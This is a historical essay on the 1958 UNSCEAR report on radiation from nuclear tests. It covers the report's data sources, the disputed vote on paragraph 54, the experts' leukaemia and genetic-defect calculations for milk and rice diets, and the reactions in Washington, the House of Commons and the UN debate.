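By its second session the Committee had received fifty reports from 24 governments and one UN agency. Eight were Soviet and six American. Hungary sent records of abnormal radioactivity in the rain at Debrecen between April and December 1952. India sent measurements of the dose to villagers living on naturally radioactive sands in the south-west. The Nationalist government in Taiwan submitted a report as China, while the Assembly's restriction barred any report from Beijing.

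This count understates the American contribution. The six reports included the Academy's study, a large survey of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and results from the AEC's worldwide strontium programme, Project Sunshine. A year later the United States had sent more than thirty. The Committee eventually received over 200 reports from governments, and the titles in UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) fill 22 pages.

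James Barco, an American delegate, told the General Assembly's political committee in December 1958 that the United States had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in fourteen countries, analysed some 25,000 samples and trained people from ten countries (United Nations, *First Committee 1011th Meeting*, 1958). About 20 percent of the reports and papers that UNSCEAR received were American. The United States had also given the UN standard samples of strontium-90, which any laboratory could measure to check its instruments.

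So a scientist outside the United States might collect fallout at a station the Americans had helped to build, use methods they had taught, and test the results against an American standard. This gave American scientists more influence than anyone else over what others measured and where. It does not make the results wrong. Laboratories need a common standard to tell a real difference between two countries from a difference between two instruments.

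It also weakens an argument that Barco drew from the report. He pointed out that the doses in its main table were very close to those the Academy had published in 1956. But the Committee had the Academy's report from the start and relied heavily on American monitoring. The match is therefore much weaker evidence that both were right than it would be if the two groups had worked from separate measurements. The AEC had made a similar observation in July 1956, when it compared the two national reports and found no major data in either that it did not already have.

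At the same meeting in 1958, India's delegate, Arthur Lall, called the data "grossly inadequate" for working out a world average. A few countries had supplied most of it. Strontium fell mainly between 10 and 50 degrees north, where much of the world's population lives, and the amounts reported there differed considerably from country to country. He said the Committee had received nothing from a large part of the world, through no fault of its own.

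More independent data would have required a United Nations monitoring network, which the Philippines had suggested in 1955. Warren expected pressure for regional laboratories at the second session, and in 1958 the Secretary-General proposed an international monitoring service or laboratory. Both superpowers resisted, though no two countries disagreed more about testing. Warren advised that the Committee's future work should be "deliberative rather than operational", and the Soviet delegate told the political committee that such projects would distract UNSCEAR and duplicate the work of other organisations.

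### Rice, genes and radioactive carbon

Higuchi argues that the United States and Britain used their superior research resources to guide the Committee towards a reassuring conclusion, and that Japanese and Soviet scientists weakened the two countries' lead. The Japanese did so with evidence about food. By the second session, Japan had submitted an eight-part report on contaminated farm products, airborne radioactivity, fallout chemistry, fission products in water and aquatic life, and the effects of the 1954 Bikini explosion on Japanese livestock and silk production. Japanese scientists later found highly contaminated rice.

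Rice mattered because cows pass calcium into their milk more readily than strontium, so milk contains less strontium per gram of calcium than the grass the cows eat. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that plants contain 100 units of strontium-90 per gram of calcium and that the cow reduces the ratio to a tenth. People would then take in 10 units with each gram of calcium they get from milk, compared with 100 if they get it from the plants. Anyone who measured only milk in New York and London and treated the result as typical would greatly underestimate the exposure of people who lived on rice, even if every measurement was correct.

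Higuchi adds that the discovery had a racial meaning at the time, since it presented Asians as victims of the nuclear-armed West. The Soviet delegate used it that way in the December 1958 debate. He said that people who lived on rice and wheat absorbed far more strontium than Europeans and North Americans, and he accused the United States of testing in the months when the winds blew towards Asia. The difference in diet was a scientific objection to a world average, regardless of what the Soviet government said about it.

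Soviet scientists wrote papers for the second session on strontium-90 in the air, the movement of fission products from soil into crops, and the passage of strontium and caesium through cows. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an article on radioactive carbon from nuclear explosions and effects that have no threshold. If there is no threshold, even the tiny doses that future generations receive from carbon-14 do harm.

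The geneticists among them also faced opposition at home from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by the Soviet leadership. He denied that genes carried heredity and had driven classical genetics out of most Soviet institutions. His doctrine was hard to reconcile with the idea that radiation harmed people's descendants by altering their genes. But Soviet leaders wanted scientific arguments against testing, which genetics could supply. According to Higuchi, physicists and geneticists formed a coalition that served the government's campaign for a test ban while fighting Lysenko's influence. Their motives were mixed, as were those of the American scientists, several of whom advised the agency that tested the bombs.

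The Soviet geneticists met little resistance on genetic damage, because the Academy had accepted in 1956 that there was no harmless dose. Cancer was harder to agree on. The Committee concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause harmful genetic effects "and perhaps also somatic" ones. By writing "perhaps", it left the old disagreement between geneticists and physicians unsettled. The members were similarly tentative about the size of the hazard, urging great caution because they might have underestimated it but acknowledging that they might have exaggerated it.

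### Paragraph 54

The fifth session opened in New York on 9 June 1958 and lasted five days. By then the members had agreed on almost everything, including building the report around a calculation of the risk that fallout posed to the world's population. Appleyard counted only one paragraph without unanimous support, paragraph 54 of the final chapter, in which the Committee had to say what followed from its findings.

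The Soviet Union proposed that the Committee call for an immediate end to nuclear test explosions, and India proposed a statement that tests were then the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. Both proposals failed. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a news report of 11 August 1958, lists how each country voted.

| Members | Soviet text | Indian text |
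|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, United Arab Republic | For | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Belgium | Abstained | Abstained |
| Brazil, France, Japan, United States | Against | For |
| Canada | Against | Abstained |
| Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden | Against | Against |
| **Result (for, against, abstained)** | **3, 10, 2** | **5, 5, 5** |

The Soviet proposal lost heavily. It involved advice on weapons, which the mandate did not cover. Only the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria, joined the two communist members in supporting it. The Egyptians had their own reason, which was concern about possible French bomb tests in the Sahara. On the last day of the session, their representative, A. Halawani, warned that sandstorms would spread contamination from such tests across Africa.

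The vote on India's text did not follow Cold War lines. The United States voted for the text, which blamed bomb tests, while Britain voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained. The Americans probably supported it because it made a factual statement and asked nobody to do anything. The AEC could hardly deny the fact, since its own stations had done much to establish it. The Soviet abstention is harder to explain. If the three supporters of an immediate halt had also voted for India's text, it would have passed by eight votes to five. They may have thought it too weak after their own text had failed, or they may not have wanted to vote for anything the Americans supported.

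In the paragraph it adopted, the Committee described contamination from nuclear explosions as "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels". It said this contamination posed new and largely unknown hazards to present and future populations, and that the people exposed could not control these hazards. It concluded that every step to reduce human exposure "will act to the benefit of human health". Its two examples were avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". It acknowledged that controlling these sources involved national and international decisions outside the scope of its work.

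This wording let both sides accept the report. Opponents of testing had an official statement that ending the contamination would be good for people's health, though the Committee did not recommend that anyone end it. The report also said that the decision belonged to governments, which could weigh health against security, and this satisfied the testing powers. The conclusion followed directly from the science as well, because if the smallest dose may do harm, any reduction may prevent some.

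The two examples are not quite balanced. The Committee asked doctors and industry to avoid only unnecessary exposure, which allows for an X-ray that helps the patient. It made no such allowance for a necessary bomb test. Judging whether a test was necessary would have involved it in military policy, so it listed the end of contamination as a benefit. However, the Committee wrote only of ending contamination, whereas the Soviet Union had wanted to end the tests themselves. A government could meet the Committee's description and go on testing if it exploded its bombs deep underground and kept the radioactive material there.

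The Committee printed the two defeated texts and the votes in footnotes, as it had promised at the start. It then unanimously adopted the report as a whole and sent it to the Secretary-General on 13 June. Because of the footnotes, the Soviet Union could support the report without giving up its demand for a halt, and India could have its statement on record without the Committee's endorsement. That December, the General Assembly commended a "unanimously adopted report", which was accurate but left out the argument over paragraph 54.

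In a progress report covering the June session, written before the UN released the document, the Atomic Energy Commission left out the most contentious part of the compromise, the Committee's sentence about ending contamination by nuclear explosions. It quoted the sentences on either side, about the benefit to human health and about decisions outside the Committee's scope. It also mentioned that the Committee had voted down the Soviet proposal.

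Rolf Sievert, the Swedish physicist for whom the modern unit of dose is named, told the United Nations debate in December that the differences over paragraph 54 were mainly about the Committee's terms of reference and did not affect its unanimity on the science. He had a stake in this, since Sweden had voted against both texts and he was proud of the Committee's harmony. His explanation fits the Soviet text well, because a member could accept every number in the report and still think that the Committee had no mandate to call for an end to tests.

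It fits the Indian text less well. Whether tests were the main source of rising contamination was a factual question, and the Assembly had asked the Committee to report on radiation levels. But the vote does not seem to reflect a scientific dispute, because the five countries that rejected India's sentence accepted another in the same paragraph that called contamination from nuclear explosions a growing addition to the world's radiation. They probably objected to singling out tests as the main cause in a conclusion that governments would read for its political meaning.

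## What did the 1958 report find, and how did it calculate the harm?

UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1958) ran to 228 pages, most of them technical annexes. In the last of its seven chapters, the Committee combined its findings on dose and biology to estimate how many people radiation might harm. Arthur Lall, the Indian delegate, said in December 1958 that no international document had done this before. According to the history *Hazards of ionising radiation*, the British and American national reports of 1956 had made clear that nobody could yet quantify the risk. The Committee still offered numbers, but called them tentative and gave them wide margins.

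### Four sources of radiation

The Committee compared natural radiation, medical exposure, exposure at work and fallout. Natural radiation and fallout reach everyone to some degree, while medicine and work expose only some people. This difference matters less for genetic harm, because anyone irradiated before or during the reproductive years can pass mutations to the wider population. The Committee also distinguished between the sources by whether people could still control them. Governments, doctors and employers could reduce medical and occupational exposure and weapons testing, but not natural radiation or the fallout already in the stratosphere.

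The doses in the report's main table closely matched the American Academy's 1956 figures, in which natural radiation gave the largest dose, medical X-rays somewhat less and fallout far less.

*An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a United Nations paper that accompanied the report, shows how scientists arrived at such figures for fallout. The UN secretariat wrote it with a group of the Committee's experts and finished it just before the June session. The Committee had no time to study and accept the paper but thought it useful enough to release, and the United Nations circulated it with the report on 10 August 1958. Its totals are therefore the experts' own, though the experts took many of their constants from the report's annexes, and their doses differed little from those in the annex on fallout.

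The experts worked in rems and millirems (thousandths of a rem). For fallout, a rem is about the same as a rad, and 100 rems make one sievert. The experts' figures imply a natural dose of about 100 millirems a year, or 3,000 by the age of 30. If tests stopped at the end of 1958, fallout would add at most 18 millirems to the reproductive organs over 30 years, which is 0.6 percent of the natural dose. If tests continued indefinitely, fallout would eventually add 78 to 158 millirems, depending on the pace of testing. The Academy's estimate for continued testing, roughly 100 millirems, is within that range.

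Those percentages apply to the reproductive organs, which caesium-137 irradiates from the ground and from food. Strontium-90 gives the bone marrow a larger dose, and the experts had to trace it through many more steps to estimate how much leukaemia it would cause.

### From the stratosphere to the marrow

An X-ray gives its whole dose at once, whereas strontium from a bomb test goes on irradiating people for decades. The experts therefore added up all the dose that one year of testing would ever cause, whenever people received it, and called this the dose commitment. They multiplied it by the number of people and the risk:

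cases = K × P × D

Here K is the risk per person for each rem, P is the population and D is the dose commitment per person in rems. The formula has the same form as the linear calculation in the first section, but most of the calculation goes into finding D. The experts listed sixteen steps for strontium-90, from the rate at which tests injected it into the stratosphere to the final sum over the population.

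The committee started from the average rate of testing from 1954 to 1958, which had put 4.25 millicuries of strontium-90 into the stratosphere each year for every square kilometre of the Earth's surface. (A millicurie is 37 million radioactive decays a second.) It assumed that each year a tenth of the strontium in the stratosphere fell to the ground and 2.5 percent decayed. At those rates, about 80 percent reaches the ground before it decays, where it lasts 40 years on average. The committee then doubled the worldwide average because most people live in the latitudes where fallout is heaviest.

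The AEC thought that debris came down twice as fast, but this would barely change the total number of cases, because the share of strontium reaching the ground would rise only from 80 to 89 percent. The faster rate would have more effect on the highest dose that any one generation receives, because the fallout would be more concentrated in time.

The experts next used measurements of milk in Britain and at Perry, New York, and of rice in Japan to estimate how much each millicurie of strontium-90 on a square kilometre of soil would contaminate newly formed bone. Scientists measured this contamination in strontium units, each equal to a billionth of a millicurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The experts estimated 0.15 strontium units for a person whose calcium all came from milk and 0.9 for one whose calcium all came from rice.

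One strontium unit throughout the skeleton gives the marrow an average of 0.6 millirem a year. A child builds bone from whatever is in the diet at the time, but an adult replaces bone slowly, so the experts multiplied this dose by 0.5 to average over all ages. They had no good data on how fast bone renews itself, so they tried rates from zero to instantaneous, and the multiplier stayed between about 0.5 and 0.8. If bone renews itself quickly, children lose the strontium sooner but adults take up more of it, and the two effects nearly cancel.

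The experts assumed that one rem to the marrow of a million people causes 1.5 cases of leukaemia a year for 15 years, or 22.5 cases in all. They took the world's population as 3 billion. The calculation for one year of testing is then as follows.

| Step | Everyone on milk | Everyone on rice |
|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 put into the stratosphere, in millicuries per square kilometre | 4.25 | 4.25 |
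| Amount that reaches the ground (80 percent) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Deposit added up over the years it lasts (× 40), and doubled for where people live | 272 | 272 |
| Strontium units in new bone, added up over the same years (× 0.15 or × 0.9) | 41 | 245 |
| Dose commitment to the marrow in millirems (× 0.6 × 0.5) | 12 | 73 |
| Leukaemia cases, all years together | 820 | 4,920 |

In the milk column, the last step multiplies 22.5 per million by 3 billion people and 0.012 rem, which gives about 820 cases of leukaemia with the unrounded dose. By the same method, one year of natural radiation causes 6,800 cases. So a year of testing would eventually cause about an eighth as much leukaemia as a year of natural radiation if everyone drank milk, and nearly three-quarters as much if everyone lived on rice. The AEC had said in 1955 that fallout had added only a hundredth of the natural dose, but it was counting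 external radiation already received. The experts were counting radiation from strontium inside the body, including all that was still to come.

The experts also calculated the harm from a lower pace of testing, just enough to keep fallout at its 1958 rate. This meant 1.875 millicuries a year instead of 4.25, because a few very large early tests had supplied much of the fallout in the stratosphere. At that pace, a year of testing would cause 365 leukaemias assuming a milk-based diet and 2,190 assuming a rice-based diet.

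### Milk and rice

The sixfold difference between the columns comes entirely from the experts' constants, 0.15 and 0.9, which reflect the cow's filtering of strontium. In a draft of the report that American diplomats described in May 1958, the Committee put the difference in marrow dose at up to five times. Nobody at the time could have measured the difference precisely enough to tell whether five or six was correct.

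Each column assumes that one food supplies all the calcium and strontium, so neither describes a real population. The assumption is closer to the truth for some Japanese villages than for Japan as a whole, and further still from the truth for the world. The true average lay between the two columns, but finding it required surveys of what people ate in India, China and the rest of Asia, and the Committee had few measurements from most of those places. A world total could be several times too low if based on New York milk, or several times too high if based on Japanese rice.

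### Genetic defects

To estimate genetic harm, the experts needed the dose to the reproductive organs. They calculated that a year of testing at the 1954–58 pace would eventually give each person 5.3 millirems, with 4.8 from stratospheric caesium-137 and about 0.5 from debris in the lower atmosphere. More than half of the caesium dose came from the ground, and the experts had to guess how much buildings, rough terrain and weathering would reduce that portion. Other scientists had suggested dividing it by anything from 3 to 21, and the experts chose 10.

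They then needed the risk per rem, which they worked out from two other quantities. One was f, the fraction of births that mutations already affect without any man-made radiation. The other was the doubling dose, the amount that would cause as many new mutations as occur naturally. If every generation received the doubling dose, an extra fraction f of births would eventually be affected. A smaller dose would have a proportionally smaller effect:

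K = 3/7 × f ÷ doubling dose

The calculation includes the factor 3/7 because only radiation received before having children counts. The experts imagined a population in which everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70, so 3/7 of the people alive at any time have not yet had children.

The experts took f to be between 1 and 4 percent and the doubling dose to be between 10 and 100 rems, based on the report's annex on genetics. Each rem causes 43 cases per million people with the most favourable pair, 1 percent and 100 rems, and 1,710 with the least favourable, 4 percent and 10 rems. The experts used a population of 5 billion for genetic effects, presumably because these would affect later, larger generations. A year of testing would then cause between 1,140 and 45,600 serious genetic defects.

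That forty-fold range comes from multiplying a fourfold uncertainty about natural mutations by a tenfold uncertainty about the doubling dose. Every physical quantity, including the caesium, the shielding and the number of people, is the same at both ends, so better monitoring of fallout could not have narrowed the range. The estimate for natural radiation has the same range, from 21,500 to about 860,000 defects for each year of exposure. The ratio of harm from fallout to harm from natural radiation was therefore much better known than the number of victims of either, which helps to explain why governments that wanted to reassure people preferred ratios.

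### If there is a threshold

All these totals assume that harm is proportional to dose at every level. The experts also considered a threshold for leukaemia, but could say only that it might lie anywhere between 0 and 400 rems. They included both cases because the results were extremes, not because they thought either case more likely than something in between.

If radiation causes harm only above a threshold dose, harm depends on whether anyone exceeds that threshold, rather than on the average dose. The experts calculated the highest average marrow dose that people born in any one year would receive over 70 years, assuming testing at the 1954–58 pace.

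| Tests stop at the end of | Milk diet (millirems) | Rice diet (millirems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 83 | 500 |
| 1968 | 235 | 1,420 |
| 1978 | 375 | 2,250 |
| 1988 | 495 | 3,000 |
| Never | 1,130 | 6,760 |

The last figure for rice nearly equals the 7,000 millirems that natural radiation gives in 70 years. Only people born long after 1958 would receive that dose, because strontium on the ground would take about a century to reach its limit.

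These are averages over the whole marrow, but strontium is not evenly spread through bone. Cells in small cavities inside hard bone might receive about ten times the average. Assuming a threshold of 50 rems, and that the dose to these most exposed cells is what matters, the result depends on whether tests continue. If tests stop in 1958, those cells in a rice eater receive about 5 rems from strontium and 7 from natural radiation. The total of 12 is well below the threshold, so fallout causes no leukaemia. If tests never stop, the same cells receive about 68 rems from strontium and 75 altogether, so some people could develop the disease. With a threshold of 400 rems, neither policy would cause any cases at average levels of fallout. The experts added that places with heavier fallout would need their own calculation, and that far fewer people would fall ill than would exceed the threshold.

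For genetic damage, the experts used only the straight-line assumption that harm is proportional to dose, with no threshold, as the geneticists had in 1956. The estimate of 1,140 to 45,600 defects therefore applied even if leukaemia had a high threshold.

### If tests stop

If radiation causes harm only above a threshold dose, stopping tests may prevent all the harm, provided that it happens early enough to keep everyone's dose below the threshold. If harm is proportional to dose, each year of testing adds the same number of eventual cases, so stopping prevents the cases that future tests would cause but not those already bound to result from past tests.

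The experts said that their yearly figures for testing at the 1954–58 pace also applied to those five years. Multiplying by five gives roughly 4,100 to 24,600 leukaemias and 5,700 to 228,000 genetic defects from tests already carried out. Another ten years of testing at the same pace would add twice as many.

The 1958 report estimated that if tests stopped that year, stratospheric fallout would eventually deliver 24 millirems per person to the reproductive organs. People would have received only 3.2 millirems of this by the end of 1958. The rest, about seven-eighths of the total, would come from fallout still in the atmosphere or on the ground.

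### The draft figures of May 1958

American diplomats saw some of the Committee's own estimates of cases before it adopted the report. On 14 May the ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, cabled Washington about the current draft. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN* lists what continued testing might cause each year, under the most unfavourable assumptions the Committee had made:

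- 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia;
- 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours;
- 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects.

These figures were tentative. The Committee estimated cases per year, while the experts estimated all the cases that one year of testing would ever cause. If testing continues at a steady rate for long enough, the two quantities become equal, because each year then brings the delayed cases from many earlier years. On that basis, the draft's leukaemia figures are about six times the experts' range of 365 to 4,920.

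Lodge did not pass on the workings, but the experts' paper suggests where part of the difference might have come from. The experts assumed that the risk of leukaemia ends 15 years after exposure, because the available data seemed to show it declining after ten. They calculated that if the risk lasted for life, each rem would cause 52 cases per million instead of 23. Using the 5 billion people of the genetic calculation instead of 3 billion would add another two-thirds. Together, the two changes would raise the range from 365–4,920 to about 1,400–19,000. This would make up most of the difference from the draft, though it does not prove that the Committee used the same method.

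The draft range for genetic defects overlaps more closely with the experts', but its upper limit is 120 times its lower one. Uncertainty about natural mutation and the doubling dose would account for a factor of forty, and assumptions about the pace of testing for perhaps another factor of two. The experts did not calculate the number of bone tumours, but they estimated that strontium gives bone about four times the dose it gives marrow, which may be one reason the draft's figures were higher for bone tumours than for leukaemias.

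The lower limits in the May draft add up to 9,000 cases a year and the upper limits to 320,000. In the December debate, according to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, said the Committee's findings indicated that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. Over thirty years, that is 125,000 a year. This is within the draft's limits, but Zorin's single figure does not show that the draft also allowed for a total less than a tenth as large.

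### Too low or too high

The experts were blunter about the uncertainty of their numbers than most people who later used this kind of estimate. They wrote that the figures did not represent the expected result, "not even the likely one", because nobody could say how probable the assumptions were. They claimed only that they could not rule the figures out with the knowledge they had. In an interview with the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), Bo Lindell, one of the Committee's scientific secretaries, who also wrote a paper on dose commitment, called the estimate a calculation of something that was "not really possible to calculate". Its purpose was to show which quantities scientists would have to measure to attempt such a calculation.

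The least certain part of the calculation was the risk of leukaemia at small doses. In the first half of the 1950s, doctors reported extra cases among the most heavily exposed survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The review *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors for international radiological protection* recounts that by the early 1960s researchers had concluded that the risk rose at 50 to 100 rads and above, and that a straight line fitted the data. For people on a milk diet, the dose commitment from a year of tests was 0.012 rem, about 4,000 times smaller than the lowest of those doses. The survivors had also received their doses in an instant, while fallout would deliver its dose over decades.

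The report's conclusions, as the N.Z. Press Association quoted them, allowed that the estimates could be too high or too low. There were reasons to fear that they were too low. The draft described children, foetuses and embryos as probably more susceptible than adults, particularly to leukaemia and bone tumours. It mentioned possible effects on intelligence and length of life, which the three categories of case did not cover. The experts also left carbon-14 out of their table of victims.

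The 1958 report estimated the dose from carbon-14 separately from that of other fallout. Measurements in New Zealand and the northern hemisphere showed that tests had raised the carbon-14 in the air by 5 to 10 percent since 1954. Once this carbon and what remained in the stratosphere had mixed into the oceans and living things, the increase would be only a third to two-thirds of one percent. Each person would receive an extra five to ten millionths of a rem a year. Because carbon-14 decays so slowly, the total dose would equal 8,000 years at that rate, or 40 to 80 millirems. All the other fallout from tests up to 1958 would give the reproductive organs a total of 27 millirems. Including carbon-14 would therefore have made the genetic dose two and a half to four times as large, with most of the harm thousands of years away. The experts kept the two separate because they could not decide how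 to weigh a dose so remote against one that people would receive within a lifetime.

There were also good reasons to think the estimates were too high. The experts had assumed that a slow dose did as much damage as a fast one, which ruled out any recovery during exposure. Within six months Rolf Sievert told the UN that new research cast doubt on this assumption for mutations. If leukaemia also began with a mutation, he said, the long-term effect of small amounts of strontium and caesium might prove negligible. In 1962 a witness told a congressional hearing, recorded in *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, that slow exposure was perhaps a quarter or a sixth as effective as fast exposure in causing mutations.

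Sievert was not entirely reassured by the new evidence. Some fallout consisted of particles so radioactive that they could kill the cells they touched within hours. Instruments in the upper atmosphere over Sweden had recently recorded levels five times the previous maximum. An average dose to the whole marrow or the whole world gives little information about the effect of a particle lodged in one place.

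The Committee warned that, because of these delays, even a slow rise in radioactivity might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify radiation as the cause. On the experts' figures for a world that drank milk, the 820 leukaemias from a year of testing would be spread far too thinly over decades and 3 billion people to show up in health statistics.

Continuing the tests until doctors could show an increase in disease would also have made many more cases unavoidable. The strontium that would cause them would already have been in the stratosphere, where the Committee had said that nobody could do anything about it.

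## How did governments and the press use the report in 1958?

Henry Cabot Lodge included the casualty ranges in a political forecast he cabled to Washington on 14 May 1958. He expected the Committee's report to increase opposition to nuclear tests on medical grounds and to cause trouble for the United States, even though the draft ranked testing well below medical and natural radiation as a hazard.

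### Lodge's forecast

The report was mostly about the damage radiation does. In the secret cable, which the U.S. State Department has since published, Lodge argued that this long list of injuries would influence the public more than the statistics. He also thought people would object to any danger from tests, however small. That was a reasonable guess, since most of the people exposed to fallout had no say in governments' decisions to test bombs.

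Lodge conceded that few of the facts were new and that many came from the National Academy of Sciences. But the Academy had included remarks about the security of the West, which a UN committee with Soviet members would never repeat. What he called the "UN imprint" would also give the same facts worldwide attention and authority, and direct official opinion to the problem more strongly than before.

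He listed seven points that newspapers or other governments might quote without the report's qualifications. They included the higher marrow dose in people who ate rice, the susceptibility of children and the unborn, possible effects on intelligence and lifespan, and the estimated ranges of yearly casualties. The rest were general warnings about the smallest doses, the delay before damage appeared, and the effects of a slow rise in radioactivity.

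Lodge also worried about paragraph 54, the report's conclusion. Diplomats were following its wording closely while the scientists negotiated it, and the State Department regarded a Belgian draft as the best it could get. That draft already listed an end to contamination by nuclear weapons among the steps that would benefit human health. Lodge predicted that people inside and outside the United Nations would read this as a call to suspend tests.

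He considered several replies but thought none would work well. The United States could say that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment, or that the Committee had recognised considerations other than health, but pressure to suspend testing would grow anyway. It could argue that some radiation was acceptable for the sake of Western defence, but other countries thought the United States was already ahead in atomic weapons, and most of the military benefits of testing were secret. If it pointed out how uncertain the estimates were, critics would answer that any error must be on the safe side.

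Lodge thought that if Washington was moving towards a suspension, it was of "overriding importance" to announce the new policy before the report came out, presumably so that it would not look like a concession. Otherwise, he thought the government needed a constructive reply that took the medical problems fully into account.

Lodge had been more hopeful in an earlier cable, *Telegram 1259 From USUN*. He had urged the government to stop dismissing fallout as "negligible", which he thought had become counter-productive, and to publish worldwide fallout data promptly and regularly. He believed that irrational fear came partly from a lack of facts, and that the United States could gain by fully backing the Committee's scientific conclusions. He recommended candour in both cables, but by 14 May he no longer expected the facts to calm people.

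The US government was still debating its policy on tests at the beginning of August. A State Department memorandum listed the report's coming release and the approaching General Assembly among the reasons to consider the question. On 30 July John McCone, the new chairman of the AEC, had passed on a message from Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, and the physicist Edward Teller. They wanted to keep public opinion from forcing the United States to stop testing completely, and suggested proposing a yearly limit on fallout outside the test sites. Such a limit would have partly met paragraph 54, which was about contamination, without ending the tests.

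### The release on 10 August

The United Nations released the report on a Sunday. On Monday *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a story from New York on page 9 under the headline "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health". The N.Z. Press Association story began by saying that, according to the Committee, stopping nuclear explosions would benefit human health. The Committee had written about ending contamination from explosions, as one of two examples of useful steps. The story quoted the Committee's exact sentence further down, but the headline and opening presented the sentence as a judgment on tests, much as Lodge had predicted.

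The story included only the three general warnings from Lodge's seven points. It did not mention rice, children or intelligence, and it gave no casualty figures. It kept the qualifications that Lodge had expected newspapers to drop, reporting toward the end that the estimates were tentative and that the Committee might have exaggerated the hazard. Readers in Christchurch would have learned that fallout was growing, hazardous and poorly understood, but not that the dose was small, because the story left out the comparison with natural radiation and X-rays.

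In Singapore, The Straits Times (1958) led that Monday with diplomacy over the Middle East. Its front page also had stories about a tiger attack and gossip about Princess Margaret, and 39 words on the Geneva conference about detecting nuclear tests. The first five pages had nothing about the report, though later pages may have. Neither of these two Commonwealth newspapers made the report front-page news, but two newspapers can't show how the world's press treated it.

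On 21 August The Singapore Free Press (1958) did put nuclear tests on its front page. It cited informed sources in Washington who said the United States had decided to suspend them temporarily, hoping to arrange a permanent halt under an international agreement. The news came out eleven days after the report, although Lodge had advised against letting the report come out first.

### "Minute" doses in the House of Commons

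On 1 August, before the report appeared, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told a member of Parliament that the government had asked the Medical Research Council for comments on it from the council's radiation committee (Hansard, 1958). The council's statement reached Parliament later that month.

Labour members used the report to press for an end to testing. On 4 November John Rankin reminded Macmillan of the Committee's warning that even a slow rise in radioactivity "can cause appreciable damage to populations" (Hansard, 1958). The Committee had written only that such a rise "might eventually" do so. Macmillan replied that the report made clear that the dose from tests was "minute compared with other causes both natural and man-made". He mentioned luminous watches, television sets and the X-ray machines that shops used for fitting shoes, and said that a committee under Lord Adrian was looking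 into diagnostic X-rays. Rankin asked whether it was wise to add to these dangers by political decisions. Macmillan said it was not, but that it was right to look at the matter as a whole.

"Minute" was a fair description for most people in Britain if testing was about to end. According to the calculations that accompanied the report, tests up to 1958 would add a little over 1 percent to the dose that bone marrow receives from natural radiation for the most exposed generation on a milk diet, and 7 percent on a rice diet.

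Another Labour member, Philip Noel-Baker, asked whether the Committee had worked from incomplete information. The AEC's new chairman had admitted the week before that the United States had carried out 32 test explosions in the previous year, not the 16 it had declared. Macmillan said no, without explaining. He could have answered that scientists had measured radioactivity in rain, soil, milk and bone, and that these measurements would include fallout from undeclared tests. The admission was still awkward for the Committee, which depended on governments for its data.

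Noel-Baker then offered to send Macmillan evidence from Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had made his own estimates of the harm from tests. Macmillan said he would be glad to read it. Although the UN report had authority in the House of Commons, he said he must rely on Britain's Medical Research Council to interpret it.

### One report and opposite votes

The First Committee had voted on nuclear tests four days earlier, on 31 October, the day the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on the tests in Geneva. The report that accompanied the results to the General Assembly listed UNSCEAR's conclusion among the reasons delegates had given for treating the matter as urgent.

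India and thirteen other states proposed a paragraph calling for the testing powers to stop testing while they negotiated. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 970th Meeting* (1958) records that delegates rejected it by 36 votes to 26, with 19 abstentions. They adopted a text from seventeen states, including the United States and Britain, by 49 votes to 9, with 23 abstentions. Czechoslovakia's delegate complained that the adopted text spoke only of a "suspension".

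All fifteen governments on the scientific Committee took part, less than five months after their scientists had unanimously adopted the report. On India's paragraph they voted as follows:

| Vote | Members of the scientific Committee |
|---|---|
| For | Czechoslovakia, India, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |
| Against | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, United States |
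| Abstained | Japan, Mexico, Sweden |

These votes were consistent with the report, which had left decisions about testing to governments. South Africa's delegate explained that the United States and Britain would not agree to end tests without effective controls, while the Soviet Union wanted the tests to stop regardless of the outcome in Geneva. The scientists had no evidence on how to verify a ban.

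### The debate of 5 December

The First Committee had debated disarmament for three weeks. It gave the radiation report four meetings, between 5 and 8 December.

James Barco, speaking for the United States, stressed that the Committee's doses closely matched those of the American Academy and that its estimates of harm had wide margins of uncertainty. The United Nations record of his speech contains no mention of nuclear tests. He recommended the report as a guide for doctors, scientists and engineers who used radiation "for the benefit of mankind", and hoped that more research would help to master the risks of peaceful nuclear energy. Lodge had also pointed out in May that much of the report came from the Academy, but he had not expected this to protect the United States from criticism.

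The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, said that the report had political as well as scientific significance because tests were contaminating the earth. He said that the Western powers had refused a Soviet proposal to end tests permanently, and that American tests had given Pacific islanders large doses through rainwater, their only source of drinking water. According to Zorin, the Committee had concluded that it was "imperative" to halt contamination by test explosions, though he admitted that the rejected Soviet draft had made the point more directly. He overstated the Committee's position, since the paragraph in question said only that an end to contamination would be beneficial.

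Barco saw the uncertainty as a reason for more research. Arthur Lall of India agreed, but he thought exposure should be reduced in the meantime. He cited Barry Commoner's argument in *Science* that people had not known about radiation long enough to explore its effects on life, and an August resolution by an international congress of geneticists calling for more basic knowledge. Lall said that despite such gaps the report repeatedly emphasised the "imperative need" to reduce radiation levels throughout the world. He wanted data collection to continue for at least as long as the tests and their effects did.

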